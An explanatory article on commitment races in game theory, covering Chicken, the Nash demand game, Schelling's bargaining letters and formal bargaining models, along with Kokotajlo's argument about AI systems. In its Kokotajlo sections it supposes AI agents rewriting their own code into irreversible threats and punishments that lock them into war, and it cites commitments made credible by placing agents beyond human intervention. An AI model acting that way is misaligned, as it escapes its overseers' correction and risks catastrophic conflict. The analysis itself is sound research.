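# Commitment races and equilibrium selection

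## Games with several equilibria, and what it means to commit

In a commitment race, each of several parties gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to, although all of them would do better if all waited. The subject is part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The economist Thomas Schelling began it with a 1956 essay on bargaining, written during the nuclear arms race, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Since about 2019, a second literature has developed on AI systems that might one day bargain on people's behalf. Both literatures start from the problem of equilibrium selection, which arises because many games have more than one stable outcome and the rules do not determine which one the players should expect.

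### Chicken and the division game

*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme 2002) defines a game in the standard way, as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about. The players choose simultaneously and independently.

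In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best available, given what the others do. If A goes straight and B swerves, swerving would lower A's payoff from 4 to 3 and going straight would lower B's from 1 to −10, so neither has a reason to change. The reverse, in which A swerves and B goes straight, is an equilibrium for the same reason. If both swerve, they are not in equilibrium, because either driver could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by going straight.

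In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If each goes straight with probability 1/12, the other expects about 2.83 from either choice and so is willing to randomise too. The two then crash, on average, once in 144 meetings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) uses a game with the same structure for two countries that must decide whether to mobilise over disputed territory.

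A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. Any move out of the crash is a Pareto improvement, but a move from mutual swerving to "A straight, B swerves" is not, because it leaves B worse off. Each of the three outcomes other than the crash is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it exists, so once the drivers rule out the crash, they have no further improvement to agree on.

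The division game, which economists call the Nash demand game, involves the same conflict but leaves more room for compromise. Two parties each demand a share of 10 units. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each party gets what it demanded, and if they exceed 10, both get nothing. If one party demands 6, the other does best by demanding 4, since demanding less would leave units unclaimed and demanding more would leave it with nothing. Against a demand of 4, the best demand is 6. So 6/4 is an equilibrium, and by the same reasoning so are 5/5, 4/6 and every other pair that adds up to exactly 10.

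If the two parties have different equilibria in mind, one may demand 6 as its part of 6/4 while the other demands 6 as its part of 4/6. The demands total 12 and both get nothing, though each party made a sensible choice given what it expected. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this miscoordination, meaning that each player's strategy belongs to some efficient equilibrium but the strategies together do not form one. The opposite mistake, in which both demand 4, is less harmful because each still gets 4 and only 2 units go to waste. If the only possible demands are 4 and 6, the game is Chicken.

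### Why theory does not pick one

The usual argument for Nash equilibrium yields a single prediction only when a game has a single equilibrium. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to depart from it, so the belief could not last. This rules out every forecast that is not an equilibrium, but when a game has several equilibria, it gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

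How much players lose from this depends on how damaging conflict is. In Myerson's example, two people stand near an asset worth 99, and each can claim it or defer. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. If they have no shared idea of who owns the asset, each claims it 99% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They fight in about 98% of their meetings, and each has an expected gain of zero. The drivers above, who stand to lose 10, collide far more rarely. Conflict is less frequent when it does more damage, at least among players who randomise as the equilibrium prescribes.

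In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten looked for a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game from the payoffs alone. A stag hunt illustrates two of their criteria. Each of two hunters chooses between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and settling for hares. The payoffs here come from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990).

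| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The game has two equilibria: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because it gives every player more. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 4.5 from hunting stag and 7.5 from hunting hare, and must be at least 7/8 sure that the other will hunt stag before doing so is worthwhile. In general, for games with two players and two strategies each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from abandoning it alone. Here that product is 1 × 1 for stag and 7 × 7 for hare.

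Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports that Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and kept only risk dominance. Charness's own experiment, with students in Barcelona and these same payoffs multiplied by ten, also tends to favor risk dominance. Without communication, players chose stag 29% of the time. Both players chose hare in 60% of pairs, and only 17% of pairs reached the better equilibrium, where both chose stag.

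Neither criterion helps much with a division. Payoff dominance needs an equilibrium that everyone prefers, and both Chicken and the division game lack one by construction. Risk dominance does not separate the two pure equilibria of Chicken, since each has a product of 1 × 11. In the division game it selects 5/5, which has a product of 5 against 4 for 6/4 and wins by more against more lopsided splits. But a party that expects the other to ask for 4 still does best by asking for 6.

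In Myerson's retelling, Schelling replied to Harsanyi that any theorist's selection rule would be self-enforcing once everyone had accepted it. But the parties would still have to agree on a rule, and two parties who want different divisions also have reason to want different rules. The same is true of bargaining solutions, which are rules that pick out one division as fair or reasonable.

### Focal points

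Schelling's answer was that people coordinate using details the payoffs leave out. According to the American Economic Association, when his students were asked where and when they would meet a stranger in New York with no chance to communicate, many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station. Most people asked to name the same positive integer as a partner say 1. Such an answer is a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out to everyone, so that each person expects the others to expect it. Precedent, a river between two armies, or a mutual friend's coin toss can also create a focal point.

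Focal points work very well when players don't care which equilibrium they reach. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews what happens when they do. In a 2008 experiment by Vincent Crawford and colleagues, two players had to pick the same option from two labelled X and Y. When every payoff was $5, 76% picked X, enough for two random players to match 64% of the time. When the experimenters raised the payoff to $5.10 for one player under X and for the other player under Y, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. The rate was 46% with $6 in place of $5.10, and 47% with $10.

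That result may overstate the weakness of labels. In 2013, Isoni and three co-authors ran a version that looked more like bargaining. Two discs lay on a grid, each nearer to one player's base, and both players got nothing if they claimed the same disc. When the discs were of equal value, the players captured 84% of the money on offer. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, they captured 65%, compared with 49% when neither disc was nearer to either player. When the discs were worth 10 and 1, the cue barely helped (37% against 35%). So a focal point can help players coordinate when their conflict of interest is small, but does little when it is large.

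A second difficulty is that a situation may have more than one focal point. Judith Mehta and colleagues (1992) had pairs divide £10 that they could collect only by pooling four aces. When each player held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three and the other one, an equal split and a 3:1 split were both focal points. About half the players on each side still asked for £5, but 24% of those with three aces asked for £6 and 12% for £7.50. On those figures, a randomly matched pair would have had at least a one-in-six chance of ending with nothing. Myerson notes that arbitration has a related weakness. The loser of one coin toss would like another toss, or a different arbitrator, so the parties must already agree on whose decision is final.

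### What makes a commitment

If a party cannot count on the other to share its expectations, it can try to force the other to share them by making a commitment, which is a binding restriction on its own later choices. Schelling saw that a bargainer can gain by having fewer options, as a general does when he burns the bridges behind his own troops and so convinces the enemy that they will not retreat. The effect of such a step depends on whether it binds, whether others see it, and whether it is revocable or conditional.

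Unlike an announcement, a commitment is binding. Suppose a driver in Chicken only says that she will go straight. If the other driver does not believe her and goes straight, she still has to choose between swerving for 1 and crashing for −10, so she will swerve. Myerson observes that threats in general have this weakness, because their whole value lies in influencing the other party's decision, and after that decision there is usually no reason to carry them out. To bind herself, the driver has to change the choice she will face. She can lock the steering wheel, or she can agree to forfeit more than 11 if she swerves, which makes swerving worse for her than crashing.

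Non-binding messages can help players coordinate, but their effect is erratic. When Charness let one of the two players in a stag hunt send a message first, both hunted the stag in 77 of 90 pairings. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players announce their intentions in a very similar game. Both announced the better equilibrium 130 times, but both then played it in only 32 of those cases. In each game, aiming for the better equilibrium made sense only if a player was at least 7/8 sure that the other would too, so the degree of risk hardly explains the gap. The number of players sending messages may matter, though neither experiment isolates the cause. Both experiments tested only games in which the two players preferred the same equilibrium.

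Visibility matters because a commitment works by changing the other party's beliefs. If A locks her wheel where B cannot see it, B has to guess what she will do, and he will go straight whenever he thinks the chance that she goes straight is below 1 in 12. If he does, they crash, even though A locked her wheel to make him swerve.

A commitment can bind at the moment of action and still be revocable before then. For example, a driver who locks her steering wheel may keep the key. The key helps if she learns in time that the other driver has locked his wheel too, but a rival who knows she has it has less reason to yield. According to a summary by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Schelling's tactics work when the commitment is irreversible or can be undone only at a great loss, while one that can be undone with little loss wins no large concessions. The Academy adds that if both parties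 make irreversible and incompatible commitments, harmful disagreement may follow.

Finally, a conditional commitment ties a party's action to what others do. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, define it as a function from the other players' actions to one's own, as in "I go on vacation if you go". In Chicken, A might commit to match whatever B does. B then chooses between 3 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so he swerves, A swerves too, and both get 3, an outcome that was not an equilibrium of the original game. However, two conditional commitments may not determine a single outcome. If one traveller will go exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If each will go exactly when the other does, they could either both go or both stay at home.

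### The advantage of moving first

Suppose A can lock her wheel irreversibly and unconditionally before B chooses, and B can see her do it. If she locks it straight, B gets 1 by swerving and −10 by crashing, so he swerves. If she locks it to swerve, B goes straight and she gets 1. A therefore locks it straight and gets 4, more than the 3 from mutual swerving or the 2.83 from randomising. Economists call this the Stackelberg advantage, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its rival does. The advantage is larger in the division game, where a party that can bind itself first to a demand of 9 leaves the other to choose between 1 unit and none.

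Committing to match B would have given A a payoff of only 3. The unconditional commitment is better for her, and the difference comes out of B's payoff.

Moving first can help a player even when the second mover cannot see the move, although in theory it should then give no advantage. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Russell Cooper and others (1993) in which two players scored only if they coordinated, with one receiving 600 points and the other 200, depending on the outcome. When both moved at once, they reached the outcome that favoured the player labelled Row in 19% of cases. This rose to 62% when Row moved first but Column could not see the choice, so the order of moves itself seems to have acted as a focal point. When Row could send a non-binding message, they reached that outcome in 96% of cases.

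Committing also helps only if the rival can still yield. If B has already locked his own wheel without A seeing it, A gets −10 instead of 4 by locking hers.

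## What a commitment race is

In 1956, Schelling described how two parties can each post a letter committing themselves before receiving the other's letter. The same problem arises in a game of chicken when each driver locks the steering wheel before seeing the other do it.

### Schelling's letters

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir, Schelling traces the idea of commitment to graduate school, where he had been reading reviews of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing examples of the idea, and wrote it up after moving to Yale in 1953.

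The main example in Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so a seller who sees the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The third party is the bet's weak point, because the seller can offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing.

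To set such practical problems aside, Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer and seller know each other's limits, whoever first makes an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. He then supposed that they must bargain by letter. An offer binds its author once signed, but the other party learns of it only when it arrives. The buyer may sign for $16,000 while the seller's letter, already signed for $19,000, is on its way. Both are then bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale, although both would have accepted either price.

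Schelling concluded from this that each party must weigh the chance that the other has already signed, or will sign before the first letter arrives. He also concluded that a party who cannot receive letters may have an advantage, provided the other knows it, because no letter can deter that party from signing.

He did not think many real bargains looked like this. In a footnote he called it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make such commitments. The methods they have are mostly ambiguous, uncertain or only occasionally available. He also thought the danger partly corrects itself, since a party who recognises that both might commit at once has a reason not to.

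### Kokotajlo's argument

AI systems might lack the practical limits that Schelling saw, because a program could bind itself by changing its own code. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, gave the difficulty its name with such systems in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on risks from AI, published the piece on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. He dated earlier discussion of the problem to 2009 and described his own claims as strong but weakly held. His argument has five steps:

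1. An agent that weighs only future consequences gives in to a credible commitment once it knows of it.
2. Between two such agents, the one that commits first therefore gets the better outcome.
3. Each agent therefore wants to commit as early as it can.
4. Each therefore commits while it still knows too little.
5. Commitments made with so little knowledge may be incompatible, and both agents may then end up with an outcome that is terrible for both.

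The argument begins with agents Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. If A has bound herself to demand 9 of the 10 units, a consequentialist B takes the 1 that is left, even though A arranged this choice on purpose. Kokotajlo calls such agents cowards for this reason, and also bullies, because they will threaten anyone they think might give in and will not retaliate. Someone who would rather have nothing than reward A for her tactic is not a consequentialist in this sense, and the argument gives A no reason to expect that committing first will work on him.

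Consequentialists have a reason to wait, since they would make better commitments if they knew more. Kokotajlo grants that they will take this into account, but he claims that the advantage of being first makes them commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger part of a growing pot or to pass. Both do well if they keep passing, but each would like to take the larger part just before the other does.

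Kokotajlo put the point more carefully in a later comment, replying to a reader who had argued that commitments have a drawback because they give up flexibility in an uncertain future. An agent that commits too soon may do something foolish out of ignorance, while one that waits too long may not have the right commitment in place when it needs it. Some time in between would be best for everyone if the parties could coordinate, but each party gains by committing earlier than that. He therefore described the race as a collective action problem, in which each party's own best choice leaves the group worse off. On this account, the problem can arise even if nobody commits at the first opportunity, as long as each party has a private interest in committing earlier than would be best for the group.

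Kokotajlo illustrates how the commitments might clash by imagining two AI systems that think for a while about game theory, then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Each judges fairness by a different bargaining solution, so they disagree slightly about which demands count as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. Neither set out to exploit anyone, so even a commitment made purely in self-defence can contribute to the disaster.

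Hasty commitments can still be compatible. If two parties each rush to demand 5 of the 10 units, they get what a patient pair might have agreed on. Kokotajlo says he is not predicting disaster as the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that people should put far more thought into preventing it.

### What "first" means

An agent is first in a commitment race if it commits before learning of the other agent's commitment, and the other learns of this commitment before making its own. Kokotajlo warns that "first" does not refer to clock time. Each agent learns about the other on its own timeline while also making choices, and at any point its choices yield to the commitments it has learned about so far.

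In Schelling's example, a seller who signs on Monday gains nothing over a buyer who signs on Tuesday if the seller's letter is still in the post when the buyer signs. A later commitment can also win. Suppose A works out on Monday that B will lock his wheel on Tuesday whatever she does. If she responds only to consequences, she will plan to swerve, so B has won before he locks his wheel. A reliable prediction affects her choice in the same way as seeing the locked wheel would.

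Intelligence can therefore be a disadvantage. The party that is better at predicting its rival is more likely to learn of the rival's commitment while it can still adapt, and so more likely to be the one that adapts. Kokotajlo drew this conclusion in the same reply to his reader, arguing that someone who knows nothing can impose a self-serving plan by resolving to go to war if it is refused, as long as their opponent is cowardly and knows enough to foresee that resolution. Schelling had similarly observed that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

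Knowing more can still help in other ways, such as by showing which demands the other party can meet. But it helps only if the other party's commitment is not already settled.

### A test for a race

Two parties are in a commitment race if each would prefer not to learn what the other has committed to before making its own commitment. This test draws on Schelling's example of a correspondent who cannot receive letters.

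The first example is Chicken, with the payoffs used above. If B knows that A will see his choice before she can lock her wheel, he locks his and she gets 1. If she locks hers without looking, and B sees this while he can still choose, she gets 4. So she would give up as much as 3 to avoid being the one who learns first, and B would do the same. If both give something up and lock without looking, each gets −10 and also loses what they gave up.

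Choosing a side of the road is different, because neither driver has a reason to act before hearing from the other. Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach each other on an unmarked road with no rule about sides. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass safely and each gets 3. Otherwise they collide and each gets −10. If A learns that B has committed to keeping right, she keeps right too and gets 3, the same as if she had committed first, so she gains nothing by staying ignorant. If she had to choose without knowing and thought B equally likely to take either side, her expected payoff would be −3.5, so learning his choice would raise it by 6.5. A driver who commits visibly therefore helps both of them.

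| Game | A's payoff if she learns B's commitment first | A's payoff if B learns hers first | Most that A would pay not to learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Division game, with a demand of 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Side of the road | 3 | 3 | 0 |

All three games have several equilibria, but a race also requires that the parties disagree about which one is best and that an early commitment can determine which one they reach. Rock-paper-scissors produces no race, even though the players' interests conflict completely, because a player who commits to rock and lets the other see it will lose.

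The payment in the test is worth making only if the other party knows about it. Once B has locked his wheel, learning this saves A from a crash and is worth 11 to her. The harm to her comes from B knowing in advance that she will find out and adapt. If she secretly puts on a blindfold, B has as much reason to lock his wheel as before, and she can no longer see that she ought to swerve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI, objects for a related reason to the idea that rational agents fear information. He argues that an agent could learn everything and still act as it would have wanted to before learning it. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, replies that such an agent must still decide in advance whether to let its action depend on what it learns. Letting it depend helps the agent respond well in some situations but allows others to exploit it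 in others. An agent of this kind would lose nothing by reading the letter, but it would give something up to gain a reputation for not changing its own offer in response.

### Arms races, attrition and threats

A commitment race differs from an arms race, in which each side builds up the means to fight. A missile is useful in a war even if the enemy didn't know about it beforehand, but a commitment can influence the other party's choice only if that party knows of it. Each side in an arms race usually wants to find out how many missiles the other has, while a party to a commitment race would try to avoid learning of the other's commitments.

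*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that compete to advance a technology when each advance raises the risk of a disaster that permanently wipes out every firm's payoffs. The risk disappears only when all the firms have stopped. Because the advance itself is dangerous, a firm that kept going alone would still put everyone at risk. In a commitment race, by contrast, the damage comes from the combination of two commitments, either of which would have been harmless alone. In the game of Chicken, if only one driver locks her wheel in plain view, there is no crash because the other swerves.

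A war of attrition is closer to a commitment race, because it too is a contest over who yields. Both parties lose value while they wait, and whoever holds out longer wins. But either party can concede at any moment, and both keep deciding whether to do so. A party to a commitment race tries to remove its own option to concede before the contest starts. The waste also happens differently. Attrition uses up value gradually until one side concedes, whereas a commitment race destroys value when both sides have committed and neither can back down.

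Both kinds of contest can appear in one negotiation. *Brook No Compromise* models bargainers who choose when to commit to "hardball". Softer types, who are more willing to compromise, tend to delay, so a player can learn about the other's type from its timing. If one player races to commit whatever its type, the other can no longer learn from that player's timing. The other player then learns more slowly and waits longer, which prevents some mistaken attempts to commit first. Kokotajlo's argument treats the two sides as alike, so it cannot account for this effect.

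A simple threat needs only one party that can bind itself. In Schelling's example, North can leave the status quo for an outcome that is better for him and worse for East, and East's only possible response would hurt them both. Committing early to a fixed action, which would help East in Chicken, gains him nothing here. He has to make a conditional commitment to do nothing if North stays put and to hurt them both if North moves.

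The threat turns into a race when its target can make commitments too. If North commits himself to moving before he hears the threat, East can no longer deter him, and carrying out the threat would only add to East's losses. Schelling's practical example is the time lock on a bank vault, which works because the staff cannot open the vault however frightened they are. It works best if robbers know about it before they arrive. Kokotajlo likewise says that a party that can do serious harm can extract concessions unless the would-be victim has credibly committed first to refusing. If the robber and the bank have each committed without knowing about the other's commitment, the robber carries out his threat and the vault stays shut.

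### Would capable agents see it coming?

An obvious objection is that a highly capable AI system would see, as readers of the argument do, that two rash commitments may end in war, and would choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that what an agent foresees depends on when it commits. An agent under pressure to commit early may do so before it is as wise, in the relevant respects, as the people who now worry about the problem. Even an agent wiser than they are may make a mistake that nobody has anticipated.

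The reply is right that ability developed later cannot improve a commitment made earlier. But avoiding the simplest version of the disaster takes little knowledge. A only needs to realise that B may already have locked his wheel, which is the deterrent Schelling noticed. Suppose she expects him to lock it soon if he has not already, so waiting gets her 1 either way. Locking hers gets her 4 if he can still swerve and −10 if he cannot. Locking is therefore worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he has already locked his is below 3 in 14, or about 21%.

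The deterrent weakens as it succeeds, though, because if both drivers hold back, each has less reason to fear that the other has already locked, and locking becomes attractive again. So foresight can reduce racing without removing the motive for it. After Kokotajlo's reply, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that agents will commit while they know too little. He shows why they would commit sooner than is best for the group, but not that they would do so before they had learned how to avoid most clashes. That might well depend on whether an agent feels the pressure in its first hour of reasoning or after years.

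A more recent form of the objection disputes the claim that the earlier commitment wins. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) considers superintelligent AI systems that bargain by reasoning about each other, without any contact. It argues that the agents who win by committing very early in thought experiments are so simple that they resemble rocks, which cannot be negotiated with. In reality, such an agent would either be too stupid to have any power or have been built by a cleverer agent that had already made its own commitments. In the second case, other parties would deal with the creator and ignore the agent it built.

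This is a good reason not to reward every stubborn object that someone puts in the way, but it is less useful for settling what happens between the creators. The same post accepts that the creators all know the advantage of committing before they read each other's commitments, and that doing so risks a race.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other bad arguments for urgent action, and so be too incompetent to hurt anyone. He says he hopes so but would not count on it. The objection assumes that the argument for haste is silly, but in Chicken it is not, because a driver who locks first gets 4.

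### Why people seldom fight, and whether reputation would help

Costly fights and surrender to threats are fairly rare in human society, but Kokotajlo argues that they may be more common among AI systems, mainly because people find it hard to commit. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless because she could not bind herself to carry it out. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its code, and might also find it easier to convince others that it had. Some systems would also be harder to retaliate against than people are. Kokotajlo adds that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among people, especially where no authority keeps order, and that the aim should be for AI systems to do better than humans.

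This answer fits Schelling's footnote well. If people largely avoid commitment races because they are bad at making commitments, their record is little evidence about agents that are good at it. But the whole argument then depends on the ability to make commitments, and being able to alter one's own code may not be enough. A system that can rewrite itself once may be able to do so again and undo the commitment. The earlier commitment wins only if the change is hard to reverse and the other party can tell that it is.

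*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to such agents. If several actors delegate in this way with incompatible commitments, a commitment race may result. Schelling described an older version of the tactic, in which a principal sends a messenger with a final offer and makes sure the messenger is too far away to receive new instructions before time runs out.

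Reputation is another reason for restraint. A child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so even someone who cares only about consequences may refuse. Kokotajlo accepts that most ordinary situations work this way. He expects this reasoning to fail when the stakes are high enough, or when an agent does not believe it lives among other powerful agents who will bully it if it shows weakness.

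The two running examples support his point about the stakes. In the division game, B loses only 1 by refusing a demand for 9. If that refusal leads one later opponent to ask for 5 instead, B gains 4, which more than makes up for the loss. In Chicken, B loses 11 by refusing to swerve. Even if his reputation then makes every later opponent swerve, he gains only 3 each time and needs four such meetings to come out ahead. If the first crash kills him, there will be no later meetings.

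Where reputation matters, it can also help the bully. Schelling called a pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. A union that negotiates with many employers can point out that conceding to one would weaken it with all the rest, an argument unavailable to an employer that deals with only one union. Kokotajlo likewise argues that the first to commit can keep control even when the parties meet repeatedly. He cites the folk theorem, a game theory result showing that repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes if players expect to be punished for departing from them. He later explained that he meant the theorem only to suggest how a party might get its way if everyone starts out expecting it to punish them, not to prove the point.

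Reputation casts doubt on the first step of the argument, that agents who care only about consequences give in to credible commitments. Such an agent gives in when yielding is best for it over all the encounters it expects, which depends on how many there are and how much a fight would harm it. The argument for expecting a race is therefore strongest when the parties expect to meet once and have a great deal at stake.

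## When both sides try to commit

Kokotajlo explains why each party would like to commit first, but not how often two parties who both understand the danger would still end up in conflict. Economists have studied that question since 1982, mostly with models in which two parties divide a pie of size 1, so a share of 0.6 corresponds to 6 units in the division game. Some of these models predict that the parties will usually clash and others predict immediate agreement, mostly because they make different assumptions about backing down.

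### Not knowing who can retreat

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982) gave the first formal model of Schelling's idea. Two parties announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, bargaining ends. If not, each party learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose, and then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, both get nothing.

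Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, rebuilds this model in a slightly simpler form. Backing down costs a party either nothing or more than the whole pie, in which case the party is stuck. Each party has the same probability q of being stuck, independently of the other. If both back down, each receives what the other offered plus half of whatever is left over. (Crawford had fixed this compromise in advance.)

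Suppose q is 0.2 and B demands 5 of the 10 units. A could also demand 5 and be sure of getting it. If she demands 6, one of four things happens.

| | Chance | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are stuck | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Only A is stuck | 16% | 6 | 4 |
| Only B is stuck | 16% | 5 | 5 |
| Neither is stuck | 64% | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A does better by asking for 6, which gives her 5.28 on average. When B is free to back down, he does, because he cannot tell whether she is stuck, and backing down gives him 4.4 on average while holding out gives him 4. But B has the same reason to ask for more, and in one equilibrium both demand 6. Each then expects 4.8, which is less than the 5 they could have had but more than the 4 that either could secure by giving in at the start. In 4% of cases both are stuck and the whole pie is lost, although neither misjudged anything.

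A's gamble works because B can probably back down. If q were 0.6, B would probably be stuck at 5, and A would expect only 3.52 from demanding 6. Dutta proves that when q is below one-half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse. At higher values, equal demands can be an equilibrium, but there is always another with incompatible demands, which ends in impasse with probability q². So two parties who are almost certain to be stuck may still ask for too much and, on average, lose nearly everything.

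### Paying for an attempt

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, reach a starker result. In their model, each party can attempt a commitment at a small cost c. The attempt succeeds with probability q, in which case the party cannot back down. If the attempt fails and the other party is committed, the uncommitted party has to accept whatever the other has left for it. If neither party ends up committed, they receive a division that the model fixes in advance.

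A version with only two options shows how this works. Each party either waits or tries to claim the whole pie, and two uncommitted parties split it equally. Suppose B tries. If A waits, she gets half the pie when his attempt fails and nothing when it succeeds, so she expects (1 − q)/2. If she tries too, she gets the whole pie when only her attempt succeeds and half of it when both fail:

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 − c

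If B tries to commit, A gains q(1 − q)/2 − c by trying rather than waiting. If B waits, her gain from trying is larger, q/2 − c. So as long as c is below q(1 − q)/2, A does better by trying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Conflict occurs when both attempts succeed, which has probability q².

If q is 0.8 and c is 0.01, a party whose rival tries to commit expects 0.07 more of the pie by trying than by waiting. If both try, each expects 0.17, compared with 0.5 if both wait, and they end in conflict 64% of the time. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither made it. The table shows the results for other values of q, with c still at 0.01.

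| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Gain from trying if the rival tries | Each party's expected payoff if both try | Chance of conflict if both try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.365 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.039 | 90% |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 100% |

When both sides try to commit, better commitment devices make both worse off. A small chance that an attempt will fail is enough to keep both sides trying, because each hopes that only its own will succeed.

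That hope disappears when attempts never fail. A party that tries to commit against a rival who also tries then only loses c, so the game becomes a form of Chicken. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that three outcomes survive. In two, one party takes everything. In the third, both randomise and conflict is very likely. With c at 0.01, each tries 98% of the time, they clash in about 96% of meetings, and each has an expected payoff of 0.01. In a working paper a year earlier, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) had concluded that a strongly unequal relationship of authority was the only viable alternative to costly conflict.

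### Why moderate demands disappear

Ellingsen and Miettinen let the parties demand any share of the pie, whereas the only demand in the two-option version is for all of it. They reach their result by iterated strict dominance. They delete every strictly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some other strategy does better whatever the rival does, then delete any that have become dominated as a result, and so on. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the steps for commitment attempts that always succeed. The same steps also work when attempts can fail, if the parties are risk-neutral and so care only about their average share.

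In the division game, the first step removes every commitment to 5 or less, because A does at least as well by waiting and avoids the cost c. If she waits and B is uncommitted, she gets 5. If B is committed, she gets whatever he has left, and no commitment of her own could have given her more.

After this step, every remaining commitment demands more than 5, so any two clash. A does better than committing to 7 if she instead tries to commit to all 10 with probability 70% and otherwise waits. Suppose her attempt to commit would succeed. If B is uncommitted, the demand for 7 gets her 7 and the gamble gets her 8.5 on average. If B is committed, the demand for 7 gets her nothing and the gamble gets her at least as much. The gamble also costs less on average, since she pays c only 70% of the time. The same reasoning rules out every other demand between 5 and 10, which leaves the two-option game.

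So the shortcut loses nothing in its treatment of the demands. It does simplify the division between two uncommitted parties, which need not be equal, and the parties' attitude to risk. If A's preset share is a, her gain from trying when her rival also tries becomes q(1 − q)(1 − a) − c. With q at 0.8 and c at 0.01, trying is still worthwhile unless her preset share is more than about 94% of the pie.

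The cost of committing matters most in the first step. If B knew that A was bound to 5, he would gain nothing by committing to more than 5, but A will not pay for a promise to take what she expects to get anyway. Miettinen and Vanberg (2024) extend this work to three or more bargainers in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* and observe that a small cost can make impasse considerably more likely than in Crawford's model. The cost can be vanishingly small, and Ellingsen and Miettinen obtain similar results even with c at zero if they also delete strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

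Crawford's model and the 2008 one fix in advance what each party gets if neither is committed. Tatur points out in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that, because of this, the models explain little about who gets what, though they can explain waste. In Tatur's model, two parties who are both free to back down meet somewhere between their proposals, so they have a reason to announce tough positions even if they will almost certainly abandon them. Tatur's example is a 2015 German wage round, in which the union IG Metall demanded 5.5%, employers offered 2.2%, and they settled on 3.4%.

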